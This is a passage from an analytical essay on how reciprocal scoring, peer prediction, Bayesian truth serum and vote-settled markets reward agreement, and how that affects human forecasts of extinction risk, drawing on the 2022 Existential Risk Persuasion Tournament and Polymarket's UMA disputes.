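The result also holds without bell-shaped errors. Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for “Social Value of Public Information”* (2002) describes a yes-or-no version with two players. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, the public signal is "no", and each signal, public or private, is right 80% of the time. A player whose private signal is "yes" should put the probability of "yes" at 50%, and one whose private signal is "no" should put it at 6%. If the players put a weight of 0.9 on agreement,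 they instead report 24% and 18%, both close to the 20% that the public signal alone would justify.

### Common knowledge

When a scheme rewards only agreement, forecasters give no weight to their private evidence and all report the published figure. This is a special case of Waggoner and Chen's finding that, for any question and any pattern of evidence, output agreement elicits only common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If all twelve members of a team have read an article but none knows that the others have, its contents are not common knowledge.

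Reasoning about each other can even lead two people away from what they both know. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players each say whether a hidden shape is a star or a triangle, and they win if their answers match. There are three possible cases.

| Case | Probability | Shape | What player 1 can tell | What player 2 can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Star | It is case 1 | It is case 1 or 2 |
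| 2 | 35% | Triangle | It is case 2 or 3 | It is case 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | Triangle | It is case 2 or 3 | It is case 3 |

Suppose player 2 honestly names the shape he thinks is more likely, which is a star in cases 1 and 2 and a triangle in case 3. When player 1 knows the shape is a triangle, she puts a 58% chance on case 2, in which player 2 says "star", so she says "star" too. She now says "star" in every case, and his best reply is to do the same. Both therefore say "star" in case 3, even though both are certain that the shape is a triangle.

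This cannot happen if the players report a number and are penalised by the squared distance between their answers. Waggoner and Chen prove that the same kind of reasoning then leads players to the estimate that common knowledge supports. An organiser who rewards agreement therefore has a reason to ask for probabilities instead of "above" or "below", although the answers will still reflect only common knowledge.

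### Why extinction questions are exposed

Common knowledge about extinction risk consists largely of a few famous estimates, such as the medians from the 2022 tournament. Experts have read these estimates and know that other experts have too.

Private evidence is also scarce, because experts mostly rely on the same papers. If a forecaster's private evidence has a quarter of the precision of the published estimate, she moves from 1% to 1.6% even if she cares only about the truth. She should give weak evidence little weight, so this small move isn't herding. If she instead puts a weight of 0.9 on agreement, she reports 1.06%.

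Events don't correct the published estimate either, because another year of survival barely changes the odds between a low estimate and a high one. Each new tournament publishes another median. If readers treat a herded median as a second independent estimate, the published evidence seems twice as precise, although nobody has learned much. In the example above, the share given to new private evidence would then fall from 9% to 5%.

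### The reply from reciprocal scoring

Defenders of reciprocal scoring have three answers, each with some force. The first is that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake, which keeps the weight they put on agreement below 1 in Karger and colleagues' model. But that weight rises with the prize, and it reaches 0.9 if the prize matters nine times as much to a forecaster as the truth does.

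The model's result that a larger prize buys more effort depends on the absence of a published estimate. If we add one, and measure the prize in units of the forecaster's concern for the truth, the value of slightly more private precision is

(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r))².

Without a published estimate, a is zero, and a prize worth nine times her concern for the truth makes research ten times as valuable to her. If there is a published estimate as precise as her own evidence, the same prize makes research only a third as valuable as it would be with no prize. She can already predict most of what the others will say, so research mainly helps her get closer to the truth, which the prize has made a less important part of her payoff. The organiser may therefore get less research by paying more for agreement on a question with a well-known answer.

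The second answer is that teammates share their research, which can help a great deal. If twelve forecasters each have independent evidence pointing to 10% and pool all of it, the team's evidence is twelve times as precise as one member's. At a weight of 0.9, that evidence's share rises from 9% to 55% and the report rises from 1.2% to 3.6%. If the other team does the same, each team can expect the other to have moved. But if all twelve bring the same three papers, the team's evidence is hardly more precise than one member's, and the report stays near 1.2%.

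The third answer is to keep the teams apart, which stops one team's mistakes from spreading directly to the other and makes their agreement more informative. Isolation doesn't remove the influence of estimates that both teams read before the tournament started.

### Schemes that subtract the expected answer

Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum handle shared information better because they reward answers that are more common than expected. An expert therefore gains little by repeating what everyone already expects.

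The difference matters when people misjudge one another's views. The Noisy Channel, a blog about information retrieval, discusses the truth serum as a remedy for pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but think that the others accept it. Suppose 70% of a panel judges the risk to be above 1%, but everyone believes that only 30% do. Under output agreement, they all say "below". Under the truth serum, each panelist expects that 30% will say "above" and that the group will predict 30%, so she expects the same score whether or not she is honest. If everyone is honest, "above" scores +0.85 and the surprisingly popular method selects it.

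A self-resolving market also gives published estimates no extra weight, but all these advantages depend on common priors and honest colleagues.

### Stock answers

The simplest way to coordinate is for everyone to give a stock answer, such as 0 or 1%. Waggoner and Chen show that schemes without a ground truth almost always have an uninformative equilibrium. They prove this by ignoring everyone's evidence and treating the payment rule as an ordinary game. If that game has an equilibrium, as nearly all games do, players can follow it whatever they know. The table compares honesty with a stock answer on the example panel, assuming that a stock answer takes no effort.

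| Scheme | Average payment if all are honest | Average payment if all give a stock answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring, $100 prize | $97.71 | $100 |
| Peer prediction on one question | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Peer prediction across many questions | 0.051 | 0 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 |
| Self-resolving market | Above 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the other team's average, as in the earlier example. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters score as well if everyone says 0% as they do if everyone says 1%, so the organiser cannot assume that forecasters who all give a stock answer will choose a sensible one. Scoring against the crowd's average forecast has the same weakness.

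If every expert says "above" when she means "below" and vice versa, and swaps her predictions to match, each earns exactly what she would have earned under the truth serum by being honest. Such a reversal is unlikely in practice because the experts would have to agree on it first, whereas a tacit agreement on 1% is much more plausible.

On a small panel, a lone rare answer scores so highly that an expert could raise her score by departing from the stock answer, whether or not she had any evidence.

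### Deals between friends

Under reciprocal scoring, two friends on opposite teams gain little by agreeing on a number, because one forecast in a team of twelve barely moves the median. Sharing information helps them more. If the platform shows one friend his team's median, he can pass it on, and the other can match it without doing any research.

Another of Karger and colleagues' safeguards is to score each forecaster against a randomly chosen member of the other team, which makes a leaked median less useful. But if two friends on opposite teams have a private agreement, it pays in full whenever the organiser pairs them, which happens one time in twelve on teams of twelve. In peer prediction with a panel of 20, the chance is one in 19.

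Friends gain little by colluding under the Bayesian truth serum. If one predicts that almost nobody will give the other's answer, he raises his friend's score but loses almost exactly as much on his own prediction. In multi-question peer prediction, two friends can agree on a code, such as answering "above" whenever the question begins with a vowel. If half the questions do, the friends earn ten times as much as they would by answering honestly whenever the organiser pairs them.

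In a self-resolving market, a trader who wants a friend's help in colluding needs that friend to be the last trader, who gets a flat fee and so loses nothing by reporting whatever number she asks for. But she doesn't know who will be last. In the market of about 78 traders described earlier, a friend who reports has only about a 1 in 78 chance of being last.

### Blocs with a cause

Some forecasters would give up the prize to influence the result. An expert who thinks the world is neglecting the risk of extinction may want the published forecast to be high, and one who thinks fear of extinction is harmful may want it to be low. The prizes in a typical tournament are small compared with the funding its results might affect.

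Reciprocal scoring by squared distance barely penalizes exaggerating a small risk. Suppose nine members of a team of twelve give forecasts spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, with a median of 1%. If the other three all report 10% or more, the team's median rises to 2.5%.

Members of the other team earn most by predicting that median, so if they expect the bloc to raise it, they have a reason to raise their own forecasts too, whatever they believe about extinction. In an ordinary tournament, they would do best to ignore the bloc. Here, a well-known group of campaigners can influence both teams' forecasts even if all its members are on one team.

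The false predictions described earlier can defeat the surprisingly popular method even on a large panel. Suppose the example panel has 100 experts in the low-risk world. If all answer honestly, a tenth say "above" and the average prediction for "above" is 17%. A bloc drawn evenly from the panel needs only seven members to make the method wrongly select "above". They all say "above" and predict that nobody else will, which raises the actual share to 16.3% and lowers the average prediction to 15.4%. The bloc would need 45 members to win a majority vote.

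Pushing the verdict down is harder. In the high-risk world, half the panel honestly says "above", while the average prediction is that 24% will. To change the verdict, a bloc needs 21 members who all say "below" and predict that 100% of the panel will say "above". A majority vote would be easier to swing, since a single defector from an even split could do it.

A bloc can also use false predictions to raise its truth serum scores. In the low-risk world, the ten honest "above" experts each predict 32% for their own answer. If they all agree to predict 0.1% instead, the geometric mean of all the experts' predictions falls from 16% to 9%, and "above" becomes more common than predicted instead of less common.

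| Score of each "above" expert | Honest prediction of 32% | False prediction of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | −0.47 | +0.10 |
| Prediction score | −0.14 | −0.37 |
| Total | −0.61 | −0.26 |

Each bloc member gains 0.35, which comes out of the other 90 experts' scores. In the high-risk world, the 50 "above" experts would also gain from the same lie, by 0.19 each. The prediction score discourages this somewhat, because each member would do even better by predicting honestly while the others lied. Members who only want money may therefore abandon the plan, though a group that wants to promote a cause has another reason to keep to it.

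### Markets settled by votes

Some prediction markets already pay people according to a vote instead of an independent ruling. On Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency on events such as elections, anyone who posts a $750 bond can propose a result, and others can challenge it (CoinDesk, 2025). Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed results. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and voters on the losing side pay a penalty.

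This is a form of output agreement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, calls it a Keynesian beauty contest. It usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to coordinate on, but a voter may abandon the truth if she sees that large holders support another answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that the winning vote in such a system defines the correct answer, so there is no independent answer to check it against.

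A Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025 drew about $7 million in trades. CoinDesk reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Someone had proposed "yes" as the outcome, and the voters upheld it after a challenge. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but refused refunds.

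CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* describes one account that held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". The article adds that no participant seems to have made a large profit, and UMA's supporters deny that this was an attack. The vote clearly departed from the public evidence, but it is weaker evidence of a profitable plot.

The other famous dispute was over what counts as a suit. The question was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear one before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers, which the BBC called a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. UMA's voters decided on "no". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that critics blamed concentrated voting power and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder rejected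 claims of manipulation.

The incentive to manipulate such a vote can be large. Liu and colleagues explain that once the true answer is clear, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing, so someone who can swing the vote can buy them and collect their full value. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* compares $242 million in trades on the suit with the $95 million total market value of UMA tokens. That comparison somewhat overstates the danger because the same contract can be traded many times, but an attack can be worthwhile even when the money at stake is less than the value of all the tokens.

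*SoK* found that the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6% of votes. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, found that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money on the result. UMA's foundation says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. One voter who regularly bet on the disputes he judged told the reporters that voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. He had an interest in saying so, but his complaint matches the theory that a voter has little reason to do research if she can predict the majority without it.

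Voters also showed signs of herding. They argue about cases in a public chat before they vote. A service that votes on behalf of many token holders cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders treat its position as a guide to how everyone else will vote.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that in one large set of markets, more than 99.7% of first proposals each month from September to November 2025 matched the final settlement. The figure partly reflects the rules, since an unchallenged proposal becomes final automatically, but traders with money at stake had reason to challenge bad ones. Wen and colleagues asked language models to judge 259 disputed markets using information from before the final decision. The best model agreed with UMA 90% of the time, so even disputed outcomes usually match what an outsider would conclude from public sources.

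We should not expect a vote on extinction risk to work as well. A voter who wants to match the majority on a football result can look up the score, and knows that everyone else can too. For the probability of extinction, which nobody can look up, the obvious answer to coordinate on is a famous estimate or a round number. The dispute over the suit is a closer parallel, because the voters could all see the same photographs but still had to guess how others would interpret them.

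In other respects an extinction panel is safer. Its organiser can give each member one vote, check identities and forbid side bets, none of which UMA does, and can also keep members from discussing their answers. But the organiser can't use the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, in which a trusted second panel reviews suspicious votes and takes money from those who voted for an objectively wrong answer. A second panel can check whether two governments signed a deal. On extinction, it could detect a conspiracy or a bad argument, but it couldn't prove that a vote was wrong, because it would have no right answer to check the vote against.

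### The schemes compared

The table applies when the organiser has no outcome to use as a check. "Single question" means that the scheme can work without similar questions to compare.

| Scheme | What it asks for | Single question? | What it assumes about priors | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | A forecast close to another team's median | Yes | No shared starting point that pulls reports together | Herding toward published estimates; stock answers; leaks; blocs that others follow |
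| Peer prediction | An answer | Yes | A common prior that the organiser knows | Better-paid stock answers; deals if partners are predictable |
| Multi-question peer prediction | Answers to many similar questions | No | Little knowledge of the prior, but interchangeable questions | Codes based on visible features; no reward for a sound general outlook |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Yes, with a large panel | A common prior that the organiser need not know | Effortless stock answers; false predictions by blocs; rare answers on small panels |
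| Choice matching | An answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Yes | No common prior, but people must expect those who agree with them to predict better | Stock answers; experts with nobody to match |
| Surprisingly popular method | An answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Yes, with a large panel | A common prior and knowledge of how common each answer would be in each world | Small blocs; minorities that are aware of their position but wrong; no payment for honesty |
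| Scoring against the crowd's average | A probability | Yes | No common prior, but each forecaster must expect the average to equal her own belief | Herding; stock answers; blocs that shift the average |
| Surrogate scoring | A probability, with colleagues' answers as a noisy check | No | Error rates that the organiser can estimate from many questions | Shared mistakes that look like accuracy |
| Self-resolving market | A probability, given in turn after seeing earlier reports | Yes, with many independently informed traders | A common prior | Stubborn or partisan late traders; overlapping evidence |
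| Later panel | A forecast of the panel's judgement | Yes, if the panel survives to meet | None | A biased or captured panel; estimates that leave out the risk before it meets |

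## What happened when extinction forecasts were scored this way

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. It appears to be the only large tournament that has scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts of extinction. The organisers also asked participants for their own probabilities but paid nothing for those answers. The tournament's well-known estimates come from these unpaid answers, not from the ones scored reciprocally.

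In a post written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same post lists forecasts about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped.

### What participants answered and what earned money

Participants first made their forecasts independently. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the forecasts, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

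Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the payments in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| What participants gave | What the money depended on |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of short-run events | Outcomes, with bonuses in 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own probabilities for long-run risks | Nothing |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say about those risks | Closeness to what each group said |
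| Written explanations | How much they helped other participants |

For each long-run question, participants were therefore asked for their own belief and for their predictions of what superforecasters and experts in the field would forecast. This resembles the shadowing that Karger and colleagues proposed in their 2022 plan.

The money rewarded only participants' predictions about other people, so a participant lost no money by giving either an honest or a careless probability of extinction. Hadshar still describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists reciprocal scoring among the measures meant to control for bad incentives.

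Unlike the 2021 design, the tournament also didn't keep the groups apart. By the end, participants had argued with members of both target groups and seen other teams' forecasts. When superforecasters predicted what superforecasters would say, they were predicting a group that included themselves.

### The target group decides the answer

The superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave a median of 3%. The question counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

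If an organiser pays a forecaster to match the superforecasters and she understands them well, she should report about 0.38%, whether she believes the risk is one in a million or 50%. If the organiser pays her to match the AI experts instead, she should report about 3%. Her own belief affects her report only if it helps her predict the group's forecast.

Karger made the same point to Rodriguez and Harris using the example of a random person in New York. Someone asked to predict what that person would say about a complicated topic might do best by answering 50%. Reciprocal scoring can elicit a good forecast only if the target group is likely to give one.

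Forecasters have a much stronger reason to abandon their own estimates when the scoring formula uses log-odds instead of probabilities. For example, a forecaster might believe the risk is 3% but be scored on how closely she matches the superforecasters. If the penalty is the squared difference between probabilities, reporting 3% costs her only 7 cents of a $100 prize. In log-odds, her estimate is 2.1 units from the target, and the squared distance of 4.4 is almost as large as the penalty for being wrong by a factor of ten.

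Combining the two groups into one target would not avoid the problem, because the "right" answer would then depend on how many people of each kind agreed to take part. The median of all 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts must lie between 0.38% and 3%. It is the 59th-lowest of 117 forecasts, so even if every expert gave a higher number than every superforecaster, it would be no higher than the 59th-lowest superforecaster forecast. With 88 experts and 29 superforecasters, the target would be much closer to the experts' median.

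### Using the method to correct for who gets asked

Surveys of extinction risk tend to over-represent people who worry about extinction, because they are more likely to study it and to answer questions about it. The tournament had this weakness too. Karger calls its experts a convenience sample. The organisers contacted people in universities, companies and think tanks, asked their professional networks to spread the word, and chose from about 500 applicants. Concern about AI risk is common in the effective altruism movement, and the tournament report, as quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, says that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

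Reciprocal scoring may seem to offer a remedy, because everyone aims at the same target whatever their own views. If an organiser paid a group of worried AI researchers and a group of sceptics to predict the superforecasters' median, both groups might answer about 0.4%, and the choice of whom to ask would no longer seem to matter.

But he has learned only what superforecasters think, which he could have found out by asking them. If he had chosen the experts as the target, the forecasters in both rooms would have answered about 3%. The method can make the result depend less on who makes the predictions, but only by making it depend on who is in the target group. This helps if he has good reason to trust the target group and can't get its members to answer many questions themselves. On AI extinction, he would have to choose between two groups whose medians differ by a factor of eight.

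People who use the forecasts also have to choose between the two groups' medians. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as "the gold standard" for estimating the future risks of biological catastrophes, but warns that the forecasts are not necessarily correct and that the groups disagree substantially. The hours participants spent and the detail of the questions may justify preferring this tournament to earlier surveys, but they are not reasons to prefer one group's median to the other's.

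### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

The institute found that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) from every source. Hadshar shows the size of the difference for AI by singling out the fifth of each group that best predicted what others would say.

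| Group | Forecasters | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters | 16 | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 29 or 30 | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Best predictors among AI experts | 5 | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

The natural explanation is that people with good judgement both understand their colleagues and see that the risk is low. Hadshar says the lower estimates would deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others are also more accurate in general, but that nobody yet has enough evidence to say whether this is true for long-range forecasts.

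A less flattering explanation is that people assume others think much as they do. Someone whose own estimate is close to the median will then predict the median well without having better judgement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports a finding that supports part of this explanation. Participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous overestimated the others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Bayesian truth serum relies on the same habit of treating one's own opinion as evidence about everyone else's.

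To see how much this habit would explain by itself, suppose each forecaster assumes that both groups agree with her and gives her own belief as her prediction for each group. The table adds up her losses on the two predictions, and the middle column assumes a $100 prize for each prediction.

| Her own belief | Loss under squared distance | Squared distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.088% | 9 cents | 14.8 |
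| 0.38% | 7 cents | 4.4 |
| 1.7% | 3 cents | 2.6 |
| 3% | 7 cents | 4.4 |
| 10% | $1.42 | 13.0 |

Under either formula, people whose beliefs lie between the two medians score best. Squared distance penalizes high estimates far more than low ones, so it could explain why people with high estimates scored badly. But it can't explain why the best predictors among the superforecasters put the risk at less than a quarter of their own group's median, or why the best predictors among the experts gave estimates below both medians. At least some of those people must have known that others gave higher estimates.

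Superforecasters may have scored higher because they knew the other participants better, rather than because they had better judgement about AI. Hadshar reports that they scored higher than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. She suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

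The superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' forecasts equally well, which is harder to interpret. The superforecasters may be better judges of people in general, which could have made up for the experts' inside knowledge of their own group. Or the tie could mean that experts from different institutions don't know one another well enough to have any inside knowledge.

Acquaintance with superforecasters doesn't readily explain why better predictors also gave lower estimates within each group. Some superforecasters are presumably better connected than others, but there is no obvious reason why the well-connected ones should think extinction less likely, unless they have influenced one another. The sample also has only five experts, so replacing one could change their median a great deal.

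A better test would be to score superforecasters only on how well they predicted the experts' forecasts. If people mainly project their own views, superforecasters with higher estimates should do better, because their views are closer to the experts'. If good judgement leads to low estimates, those with lower estimates should do better, even though their views are further from the experts' median. A single score that combines both targets can't distinguish between these explanations.

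### The 2025 check against real outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

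Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is encouraging for any scheme that uses a median as its target.

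The forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
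|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question shows how reciprocal scoring could have penalised a forecaster for being more accurate than her peers. Suppose she thought the chance of gold by July 2025 was 60%, and the organiser used a $100 prize and squared distance to score her against the superforecasters' 2.3%. She would have lost $33 for honestly reporting 60% and nothing for reporting 2.3%. If the organiser had waited three more years and scored her against the outcome, she would have lost $16 for reporting 60% and $95 for reporting 2.3%.

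All four outcomes also surprised the experts, but they had given each one two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. We can't multiply these ratios together, because the same advances in language models probably led to all four outcomes.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. An organiser using these results to choose a target group would therefore choose the experts for AI and the superforecasters for climate technology.

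We also can't tell from the AI results which group is right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The two surveys defined extinction slightly differently, but on these figures, even if the groups agreed about when the technology will arrive, the experts' median would still be about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

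### Does predicting people go with predicting events?

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the 38 near-term questions held different beliefs about long-run risk to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result bears on the link between intersubjective accuracy and low estimates. If the same good judgement helps people predict their colleagues, predict events and see that the risk is low, then accuracy about events should also go with low estimates. For illustration, suppose skill at predicting others has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy about events and −0.4 with risk estimates. If nothing else connects accuracy with risk estimates, their correlation should be

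0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2.

With about 150 people, a true correlation of −0.2 would be statistically significant about 70% of the time, so the lack of a correlation is some evidence against the better-judgement explanation. But the two starting figures are invented, and if the real ones are smaller, the study could easily have missed the correlation. More resolved questions would make the test stronger, and the next set resolves in 2030.

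*What did forecasters get right and wrong* does not report the more direct test, which is whether the people who predicted others best in 2022 also did better on the questions that have since resolved. The institute's announcement did say, however, that it was testing intersubjective forecasts as an early sign of reliability. Earlier research gives some reason for optimism, since Himmelstein and colleagues could identify good forecasters before any event had resolved, from how similar their answers were to other people's. But that method rewards being close to one's peers, so it doesn't show that someone who gives a very different estimate, and correctly predicts that her peers will disagree, is also likely to be right.

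### Does lasting disagreement rule out herding?

The 2025 article by Karger and colleagues reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite payments for sharing good arguments. At first sight, this is good evidence against herding, because people who were copying one another should have ended up closer together.

Participants probably didn't herd much during the tournament. They recorded their first forecasts before seeing anyone else's, and few changed their minds afterwards, so most of the final estimates can't have come from following teammates. But we can learn little about reciprocal scoring from this, because nobody paid participants to bring their own beliefs closer to the target, so they had no financial reason to herd when stating them. On the paid question, participants predicted what others would say, so moving toward the expected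 median was the correct way to answer.

To test for herding, researchers could pay one group only for matching a target and ask another group only for their own beliefs. If the paid group's reports were closer together and revealed less of what its members privately knew, reciprocal scoring would be suppressing information.

The lasting gap is also compatible with herding before the tournament. Superforecasters may have learned from one another to distrust dramatic predictions, while many of the experts may have read the same arguments for taking AI risk seriously. Each group would then arrive with a shared view, and the two would continue to disagree. Forecasts of different risks were also strongly correlated, with participants who were more worried about AI tending to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world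 is, which may be right or wrong. Peer prediction across many questions gives little reward for a common outlook of this kind.

Bayesian truth serum, the surprisingly popular method and self-resolving markets all assume a common prior, so disagreement that survives months of argument causes a different problem for them. The 2025 article notes that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long run.

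A follow-up project gave 22 people more time to argue, this time only about AI. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, whose median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and 11 concerned people, whose median was 25%. The typical sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant about 30. Karger says the two groups came to understand each other's arguments but barely converged.

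The group also forecast dozens of questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their minds. Even the most useful question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap of about 25 between the two sides. Several surprises together might close more, but the project didn't measure this. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI and the concerned group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement is about timing. The project examined why people disagreed and didn't score their risk estimates against their peers'. No later study up to October 2026 appears to have done such scoring on a large scale.

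### Effort and engagement

Reciprocal scoring encourages hard work only if forecasters think the target group is working hard too, and some participants saw the opposite. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one recalled that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Other people's notes seemed hastily written to him, his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and he gradually lost motivation. Another participant doubted that comment threads were a good way to settle such complex questions and had wanted to arrange calls.

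Karger read many of the discussions and gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar account. He said some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He also argues that the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. Both points seem fair, but carelessness does more damage when scores depend on other people's answers. A careless forecaster in an ordinary tournament mostly harms her own score, but here, if enough members of the target group are careless, everyone else earns more by predicting careless answers.

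About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the announcement. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds. He worries less about the overall estimates, because people who stayed hardly changed theirs and he thinks those who left wouldn't have changed much either. That is plausible, but the experts who signed up may not have been typical of their fields.

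The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, also reviewed the tournament report. In a later comment on the announcement, the organisation said it had used a language model to compare the evaluators' suggestions with the version published in the journal. The model's output indicated that several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical measures and inference, had not led to changes, though the organisation acknowledged that the evaluators or the model may have been mistaken. More statistical detail would be especially useful for the striking result about the best predictors among the AI experts, because it depends on five people.

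### When the format changes the forecast

One result from the accompanying survey of the public suggests that how a question is asked can matter far more than the choice of target group. A commenter on the announcement noticed that when people gave the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Some of it may have come from the examples of rare events shown with the question, as another commenter suggested.

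The employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee is probably right, but an effect one thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Karger acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how best to ask for very small probabilities, and the institute has started studying the problem.

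Reciprocal scoring would not reveal such an error, because the answer format can shift the forecasters' and the target group's estimates in the same direction. If the organiser asks everyone for odds instead of percentages, the two groups may agree just as closely on a much lower number.
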